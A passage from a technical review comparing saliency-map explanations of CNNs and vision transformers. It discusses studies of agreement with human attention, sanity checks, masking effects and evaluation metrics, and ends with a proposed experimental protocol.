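Morrison, Mehra and Perer, in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, a paper from a 2023 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, applied the same two methods to networks of both families. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 classes, for which an earlier study had collected masks of the regions that people considered important. One method was Grad-CAM. The other, XRAI, also uses gradients but scores whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. The table gives the average IoU with the human masks:

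| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | CNN | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| Swin | transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

With XRAI, both CNNs agreed with people more than twice as well as either transformer. With Grad-CAM, Swin agreed best and CaiT worst, so Morrison and colleagues' claim that transformers agreed better than CNNs is true only of Swin. The transformers' average (0.18) was slightly below the CNNs' (0.20), and Swin's lead over ResNet-101 wasn't statistically significant.

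Swin fell from first place to last when the saliency method changed, and its IoU dropped by 70%. Grad-CAM may suit Swin because Swin averages its final tokens before classifying the image, much as a CNN pools its last feature maps, while CaiT gathers its evidence in a class token. The researchers also note that the "last layer" to which Grad-CAM applies isn't clearly defined for all of these networks. With only two networks per family and 100 images, the study is too small to rank the families, but it shows that a ranking based on one saliency method may not hold under another.

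### Clicks on everyday photographs

Other researchers have collected human maps through games. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced Clicktionary, in which one player clicks on the parts of a photograph that seem most important for recognising the object. A second player sees only those parts and tries to name the object. The human map records how likely players were to click on each pixel. A later version, ClickMe, uses the CNN VGG16 as the second player and covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

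Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared such human maps with those of 84 networks, mostly CNNs but including ten they class as vision transformers. They used input gradients for every network, which removes the difference in method. They calculated the rank correlation between the network's map and the human map for each image, then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the human players. A raw correlation of 0.25 therefore counts as 38% agreement.

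CNNs and vision transformers overlap in how well their saliency maps agree with human judgement, as they do in shape bias. DenseNet121, a CNN, scored highest, at 38%, and the ViT scored 28.7%. ConvNeXt, also a CNN, scored only 22%, although it was the most accurate network in the study, at 85.8%.

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. Fel and colleagues found the same trend with the Clicktionary maps, so having VGG16 as the second player can't be the only cause. The trend also remained when they shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, which reduces the influence of individual noisy pixels.

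Zhu and colleagues found the reverse on medical images, where the more accurate network also had the higher agreement. One possible reason is that a network can gain accuracy on ImageNet by using the background, whereas people in the games clicked mostly on parts that help identify the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. Fel and colleagues also suspect that newer networks exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. But the newer networks also differ from the older ones in size and training, so accuracy itself may not explain their lower agreement. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee good agreement, since BagNet-33, with an accuracy of 63%, agreed with people no better than ConvNeXt did.

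The scores should also be compared with a baseline, the average of all the human maps. This average is a blob near the centre of the image, since that is where most ImageNet objects are. Fel and colleagues compared this fixed map with the human map for each photograph, and only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps more closely than it did.

Even in this study, the ViT would have ranked first if its attention-rollout maps had been compared with the CNNs' gradient maps. Fel and colleagues also made rollout maps for the ViT, and these had a correlation of 0.393 with the human maps. That is higher than DenseNet121's score, whether or not the figure has already been divided by 0.66.

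### Where people look

The Clicktionary study found that its click-based maps reflect processes partly distinct from those that guide eye movements. According to *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), a popular approach compares human fixations with Grad-CAM maps for CNNs or attention rollout for ViTs, so the saliency method often changes along with the architecture.

Agreement with gaze can also vary between layers of a single CNN. *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021) compared the points where people looked with the peaks of Grad-CAM maps from different layers. The peaks matched human fixations most often in early layers and least often in middle ones. A CNN with modified receptive-field sizes matched human fixations more often than the ordinary CNN.

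Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, controlled the comparison between families more closely. They studied image-captioning models, in which an encoder turns the image into a grid of features and a decoder uses them to write the caption. They combined each of two encoders, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, with each of two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes words one at a time). They trained all four combinations on the same captions with the same settings.

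For each word, the decoder assigns attention weights to the 196 positions of a 14×14 grid, and the average over all words gives the map. The researchers compared these maps with the gaze of 49 people who looked at 200 photographs. Some described the scene, and others said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The scores are percentages of the agreement between one participant and another:

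| Encoder | Decoder | Describing the scene | Describing a person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ViT | LSTM | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| CNN | transformer | 60.3% | 73.8% |
| ViT | transformer | 46.8% | 56.6% |

The CNN encoder's saliency maps agreed better with human judgement in every pairing, by 6 to 17 percentage points. But the choice of decoder explained 43% of the variation in agreement, and the choice of encoder only 9%. The encoders also aren't perfectly matched, since the ViT has twice as many weights.

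The CNN's advantage also may not mean that it relies on more human-like regions. Attention mixes information across patches, so a decoder that uses a ViT's token for a patch of sky could be using information about the person below it. The same can happen with a CNN, but probably to a lesser degree.

High percentages are easier to reach here than they seem, because they are relative to the correlation between two people's gaze maps, which averaged only about 0.25 to 0.27. A score of 89% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 to 0.24. The maps from the LSTM decoders were also almost flat, spreading attention over about 195 of the 196 positions, compared with about 18 to 26 for people. This doesn't lower the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the positions. Christian and colleagues add that a flat map may score better because it covers places that people glance at while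 exploring the scene. In the scene-description task, the best model did no better than GBVS, a 2006 program that marks the places that stand out from the rest of the image but doesn't recognise objects.

### Same architecture, different training

In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 small ViTs on ImageNet, half with class labels and half with DINO, which uses no labels. Both halves used the same architectures, with six models each of 4, 8 and 12 layers. They then showed the models the frames of a 77-second video that 104 people had watched. For each attention head, they measured the distance between the patch with the highest attention weight from the class token and where people looked at the same moment.

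Only the 12-layer DINO models came as close to the typical human pattern as typical adults did. The 12-layer models trained on labels were significantly further away, despite having the same architecture and training images. The shallower DINO models also fell short. Yamamoto and colleagues used only the five best heads of each model, chosen from 72 in a 12-layer model and 24 in a 4-layer model. This selection could explain some of the effect of depth, but not the difference between DINO and label-trained models of the same depth.

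In the later layers of the DINO models, only about 20% of the attention heads focused on the key points where people tended to look, such as the eyes of the main character. About 60% covered whole figures, and the other 20% covered the background. Averaging over all the heads would have hidden the group that resembled human gaze.

The study tested no CNN classifiers, so it can't show whether DINO would have the same effect on a CNN. But it included two CNN-based programs trained on human eye movements to predict where people look, and both appeared to fall within the range of typical adults. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from matching human gaze if it is trained to do so.

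Fel and colleagues tested a more direct form of training with the ClickMe maps. They added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between a network's gradient map and the human map:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{class}+\lambda\sum_i\left\lVert z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\right\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, $z$ rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the human maps. (The full formula also has a standard penalty on large weights.)

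This training raised the ViT's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and also raised its ImageNet accuracy. It increased agreement in three CNNs too: VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0. The ViT's gain of 44 percentage points is far larger than the original 9-point gap between it and DenseNet121, the best of the ordinary networks. Agreement can therefore improve without lowering accuracy, even though the more accurate ordinary networks had tended to agree less with people.

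The training rewards almost exactly what the test measures, so a large gain is expected and a separate experiment is more informative. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly revealed photograph showed an animal. The ordinary ViT needed more of the important regions revealed than people did to answer accurately. After training on the human maps, its accuracy rose with the visible area much as people's did, although the training hadn't included this task.

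The correlation between the ViT's attention-rollout maps and the human maps, however, hardly changed. It was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the one trained on human maps. Fel and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the ViT uses visual information in its decisions, not how it distributes attention. Someone looking only at the rollout maps would have concluded that the training had no effect.

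## What can a difference between saliency maps show?

Tonkes and Sabatelli (2022), in *How Well Do Vision Transformers (VTs) Transfer To The Non-Natural Image Domain?*, trained CNNs and transformers to classify objects from the Rijksmuseum, then compared saliency maps for three of the objects. The maps for two transformers, DeiT and Swin, mostly highlighted the centre of the picture. The maps for a CNN, ConvNeXt, highlighted other regions and changed more with the type of training. ConvNeXt at first misclassified a dish as a plate. After further training, it classified the dish correctly, and the highlighted region had moved from the top of the dish to its bottom and centre.

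These differences may have little to do with the networks, because Tonkes and Sabatelli used a different saliency method for each one: Grad-CAM for ConvNeXt, attention rollout for DeiT, and a method related to Grad-CAM for Swin. The Swin method multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, whereas Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 both in the centre and at the border, and the gradient is 1 in the centre and 0 at the border. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and gives both places a score of 1, while the Swin method gives the centre 2 and the border 0. The same network can therefore produce a map that reaches the border or one confined to the centre, depending on the method.

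Rollout could also explain why DeiT's maps changed less. In the first stage of the study, the researchers kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a new final layer. Rollout doesn't use that layer, so DeiT's map of the dish would have been the same whether the layer was trained to classify types of object, materials or artists. Grad-CAM does use the final layer. If the researchers applied it to the predicted class, as is usual, ConvNeXt's first map showed the evidence for "plate" and its second showed the evidence for "dish".

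Tonkes and Sabatelli present the maps as a qualitative analysis and judge them by eye. In the pneumothorax study by Wollek and colleagues, changing the saliency method on a single ViT raised the maps' agreement with the annotations. But using the same method for every network would solve only part of the problem, because a method can have flaws, some of which affect one family of networks more than the other.

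### Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They worked from the last layer back to the first, making new maps along the way. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

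Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation is a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to bring out details such as a cat's stripes. Both kinds of map resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any training. The stripes in such a map may therefore come from the photograph and give no evidence of why the network chose "tiger cat".

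The integrated gradients map still showed a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

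Guided-backpropagation maps for a CNN and another network may therefore agree because both trace the outlines in the same photograph. Adebayo and colleagues tested no ViTs, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a transformer called HiT. Its maps changed greatly, which the paper takes as a sign that they show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong because, although a faithful map has to depend on the weights, a method that turned the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass the test. Attention rollout would fail the first step, since randomising the final classifier leaves the attention weights unchanged.

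The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the map from a random network looked different. The method's failure in the original test therefore doesn't mean that it never reveals anything about a network. Such pictures would also suit a comparison of CNNs and ViTs, because the experimenter knows in advance which object the map should highlight.

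### Missing pixels

RISE, iGOS++ and the insertion and deletion scores all hide parts of an image and measure the network's response. A CNN needs a complete grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill the hidden parts with something, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image, and the network may respond to the filling.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared ResNet-50 with a small ViT of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers removed patches of 16×16 pixels, blacking them out for the ResNet and deleting the corresponding tokens for the ViT. When half the image was missing, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", some of which resemble a pattern of black squares. The ResNet's predictions soon changed even when the least relevant patches were removed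 first. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the object, while the ViT's new predictions were still related to it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of this contrast.

Jain and colleagues varied both the architecture and the method of removing patches. Naseer and colleagues had used black patches for both families, and DeiT-S still did far better than ResNet-50, which did no better than random guessing when half of each photograph was hidden. But their networks were trained differently, and transformer recipes often include Random Erasing, which trains a network on images with missing rectangles. Jain and colleagues trained both of their networks with only random crops and mirror images. Because neither study matched both the masking and the augmentation, neither shows how much of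 the gap comes from attention.

Part of the difference comes from training. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable. Training affects vision transformers too. In *MixPro* (2023), a DeiT-S trained with a new way of mixing images was more robust than the ordinary DeiT-S at every level of occlusion.

Jain and colleagues then examined how masking affects saliency maps. They used LIME, which hides different combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. For each network, they made maps using eight colours to fill the hidden regions and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's maps agreed with each other hardly more than random maps did. The ViT's maps were identical for every colour, but only because regions were hidden from it by deleting their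 tokens, which involves no colour.

The researchers also removed the top-ranked regions to see whether the prediction changed. The ResNet's own map worked no better than a random one when they tested the ResNet. For the ViT, its own map worked best, followed by the map from a second copy of the ViT, while the ResNet's map had little effect. Because the ResNet's map didn't identify the regions that mattered to the ResNet itself, we can't tell from its failure on the ViT whether the two networks rely on different regions.

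The choice of filling for hidden patches can reverse a comparison between networks. Jiang and colleagues counted how many patches a network needs for a confident prediction. Swin-T needed more than ResNet50 when the hidden patches were blurred (8.0 against 7.3), but fewer when they were grey (7.0 against 7.7). Swin-T had far more sub-explanations than ResNet50 with either filling, so the difference in compositional behaviour between these two networks is more robust than the difference in the size of their explanations.

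### Bright patches in the background

A ViT's attention map can highlight a patch of empty sky that has no bearing on the class. Darcet and colleagues described a likely reason in 2023. In several large ViTs, including ones trained with labels, with captions and with neither, a small share of the patch tokens had far larger values than the rest. These tokens appeared mostly in uniform areas, where a patch adds little information beyond what its neighbours contain.

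To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. Classifiers trained on the unusual tokens were worse at predicting a patch's position or pixels than those trained on ordinary tokens, but better at predicting the class of the whole image. The networks apparently use the unusual tokens to store information about the whole image. When the researchers retrained the networks with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the unusual patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother.

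Attention rollout attributes all the information in a token to the patch where the token started. If the map highlights the sky in a photo of a bird, it can't show whether the class token used the sky itself or information about the bird that an earlier layer had stored there. A CNN has no tokens, so a Grad-CAM map of a ResNet can't have this artefact, and someone comparing the two maps might conclude that ViTs rely more on the background. Changing the pixels of the highlighted sky is a useful check. If the prediction stays the same, the sky probably wasn't the evidence, although the network might store the information in another patch.

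### Equal maps, different behaviour

Even a method without such artefacts loses information when it reduces a network's response to one score per pixel. This loss can be severe for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and on a baseline. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for sufficiently flexible models, maps from such methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds to a change in the input.

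A single input is enough to see the problem. Let $x$ be the amount of visible fur, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as the actual image, and take three networks with these scores for "cat":

$$y_1=x,\qquad y_2=\min(2x,1),\qquad y_3=\begin{cases}4x & x\le 0.5\\ 3-2x & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

All three networks' scores rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so integrated gradients gives the fur an attribution of 1 in every case. The maps are identical, but hiding a tenth of the fur lowers the first network's score to 0.9, leaves the second's at 1, and raises the third's to 1.2. The result doesn't cover every saliency method (rollout, for example, isn't complete), and it doesn't apply to direct experiments, which remove some of the fur and measure the output.

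Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested 14 methods on problems for which they knew the relevant inputs. They built 21 small data sets from logical rules, such as "true if both inputs are positive", and added inputs that never affected the answer. They trained small CNNs and transformers and based their main results on those with perfect accuracy. A map failed if any input needed for the answer scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The table gives the average failure rate, with each class counted equally, for five of the methods:

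| Method | Maps that failed |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| LRP-Rollout, a form of rollout | 35% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |

No method captured all the needed inputs consistently. The ranking is also surprising, because in the weight tests Guided Grad-CAM's maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, while Grad-CAM passed. A method can thus do well on one check and badly on another. The comparison isn't exact, since the logical data sets contain short sequences instead of photographs. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller also chose the treatment of negative scores that gave the fewest failures on this measure.

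Some of the ambiguity comes from the rules themselves. If either of two inputs is enough to satisfy a rule, a map can reasonably highlight one or both. Two networks that both recognise a cat from either its ear or its tail could therefore receive different maps. Most methods had particular difficulty with the rule "exactly one input is positive", where the meaning of one input depends on the other. The arrangement of an object's parts is also a relation between places, so a map with one score per place can't show whether a network uses it, even if the scores are accurate.

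### Are transformers' explanations better?

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) claim that most saliency methods explain transformers better than CNNs. They tested seven methods on ResNet50, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, using five image sets. Their score, also called COSE, combines consistency and sensitivity.

Consistency measures whether a map stays the same when the image changes but the prediction doesn't. If the image is flipped, for example, the map should flip with it. Sensitivity measures whether the map changes when the prediction does, either because the researchers altered the image or because they used a copy of the network from an earlier stage of training. Both rely on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. If $M$ is the original map and $M'$ the new one, with any flip or rotation reversed, then

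$$C=\text{mean of }\text{SSIM}(M,M')\ \text{where the prediction stays the same}$$

$$S=\text{mean of }1-\text{SSIM}(M,M')\ \text{where the prediction changes}$$

$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 0.9 / 1.4 = 64%. The harmonic mean keeps a method from scoring well on one property alone. An edge detector, for example, would be very consistent, but its output wouldn't change with the network's prediction.

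These results for four of the methods are averages of the published scores over the five image sets. Grad-CAM++ and Guided IG are variants of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, respectively.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9% | 63.4% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
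| Guided IG | 50.6% | 55.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% |

The transformers' average was higher than the CNNs' for every method and image set except Guided IG on photographs of flowers. But the ResNet accounts for much of the gap. With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored higher than both transformers on all five image sets, and with Grad-CAM, the two CNNs' scores differed more than ConvNeXt's and Swin's did. Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers score higher because attention gives them a global view of the image. ConvNeXt has no attention, so its results are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

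A high COSE score also doesn't show that a map is faithful. A method could ignore the network's internal values and draw a fixed pattern on the object for each predicted class, such as marking the ears for "cat" and the tail for "dog". Its maps would change whenever the prediction changed and otherwise stay the same, so it could score close to 100% even if the network identified both animals by the carpet.

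A faithful map can also lose points on COSE. A network that changes its answer from one species of bird to another may rely on the head both times, and an accurate map would then hardly change. This could be one reason most methods scored lowest on the set of bird species, although Daroya and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low scores there to its large highlighted areas. A network might also use different regions in a bright and a dark version of a photograph and still give the same answer, and COSE would penalize an accurate map for showing that change. A gap in scores between a CNN and a ViT could therefore come from a difference in the networks' stability, even if the maps explain both equally well.

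### From a region to a cue

Even a perfect saliency map would only show where the evidence is. It could highlight an ear without showing whether the model used the ear's outline or the texture of its fur. The cue-suppression experiments separated such cues, but they altered the whole image. An experiment could combine the two approaches by altering one cue inside the highlighted region and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

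For example, an experimenter could smooth the fur on a cat's ear while preserving its outline, then restore the fur and bend the outline instead. As a control, the same alterations would go into an area of equal size that the map doesn't highlight, such as a paw. The following confidences are invented, for two networks whose maps both highlight the ear:

| Alteration | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
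| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| fur smoothed on the ear | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| outline bent on the ear | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| fur smoothed on the paw | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| outline bent on the paw | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Networks A and B have the same saliency maps, but A relies on texture and B on local shape. Network A loses 0.55 when the ear's fur is removed and only 0.02 when the paw's fur is removed, while B depends on the ear's outline.

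Both networks have to receive the same altered images. If their maps highlight different regions, the experimenter should alter each region in turn and show every version to both networks. Otherwise a difference between the regions could look like a difference in cues. Comparing the two networks is also safer than comparing the two alterations, because smoothing might remove more useful information than bending does. The same objection applied to comparing the texture filter with the shuffled squares.

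The choice of replacement also matters, because covering the ear with elephant skin would introduce evidence for another class and turn the experiment into a small cue-conflict test. If the fur and the outline are each enough on their own, altering one at a time would leave the model's confidence high and wrongly suggest that neither matters. Altering both together would reveal this.

### A protocol for comparing the two families

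A comparison of saliency maps needs to use the same method and resolution for both families. A second method based on a different principle can serve as a check. The networks should be similar in size and trained on the same data with the same recipe. The experimenter should train several copies of each network from different random starting points, because a gap between families means little if copies of one network differ as much. If the method hides pixels, the result should hold for more than one way of replacing them.

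Jiang and colleagues met more of these conditions than the other map comparisons described here:

| Condition | What Jiang and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| one method | used iGOS++ at 28×28 for all the networks they cross-tested |
| a second method | repeated the cross-testing with Score-CAM |
| matched training | compared networks with various recipes, but retrained variants of ConvNeXt and Swin |
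| several copies | trained five networks three times each |
| more than one filling | used blur and grey for some of the networks |

Score-CAM, the second method, grouped most networks much as the first did, but it made LeViT-256, a distilled transformer, an outlier. Deleting the pixels that LeViT's Score-CAM map ranked highest gave a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.433, compared with 0.117 for iGOS++. The Score-CAM map evidently missed much of the evidence LeViT used, so LeViT's unusual position probably came from the method.

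Changing the filling from blur to grey reversed which of Swin-T and ResNet50 required more patches, but the cross-testing groups stayed similar. The only CNN in the repeated training runs was a newer ResNet50, and ConvNeXt was not included.

The main remaining gap is that the published networks were trained differently, although all except VGG19 were of similar size, with 19 to 28 million weights. The retrained variants show the effects of normalisation and the mixing area within ConvNeXt and Swin. To isolate the effect of attention, the researchers would also have to train a CNN and a ViT from scratch with the same recipe and normalisation, then repeat the maps, the cross-testing and the alterations inside the highlighted regions.
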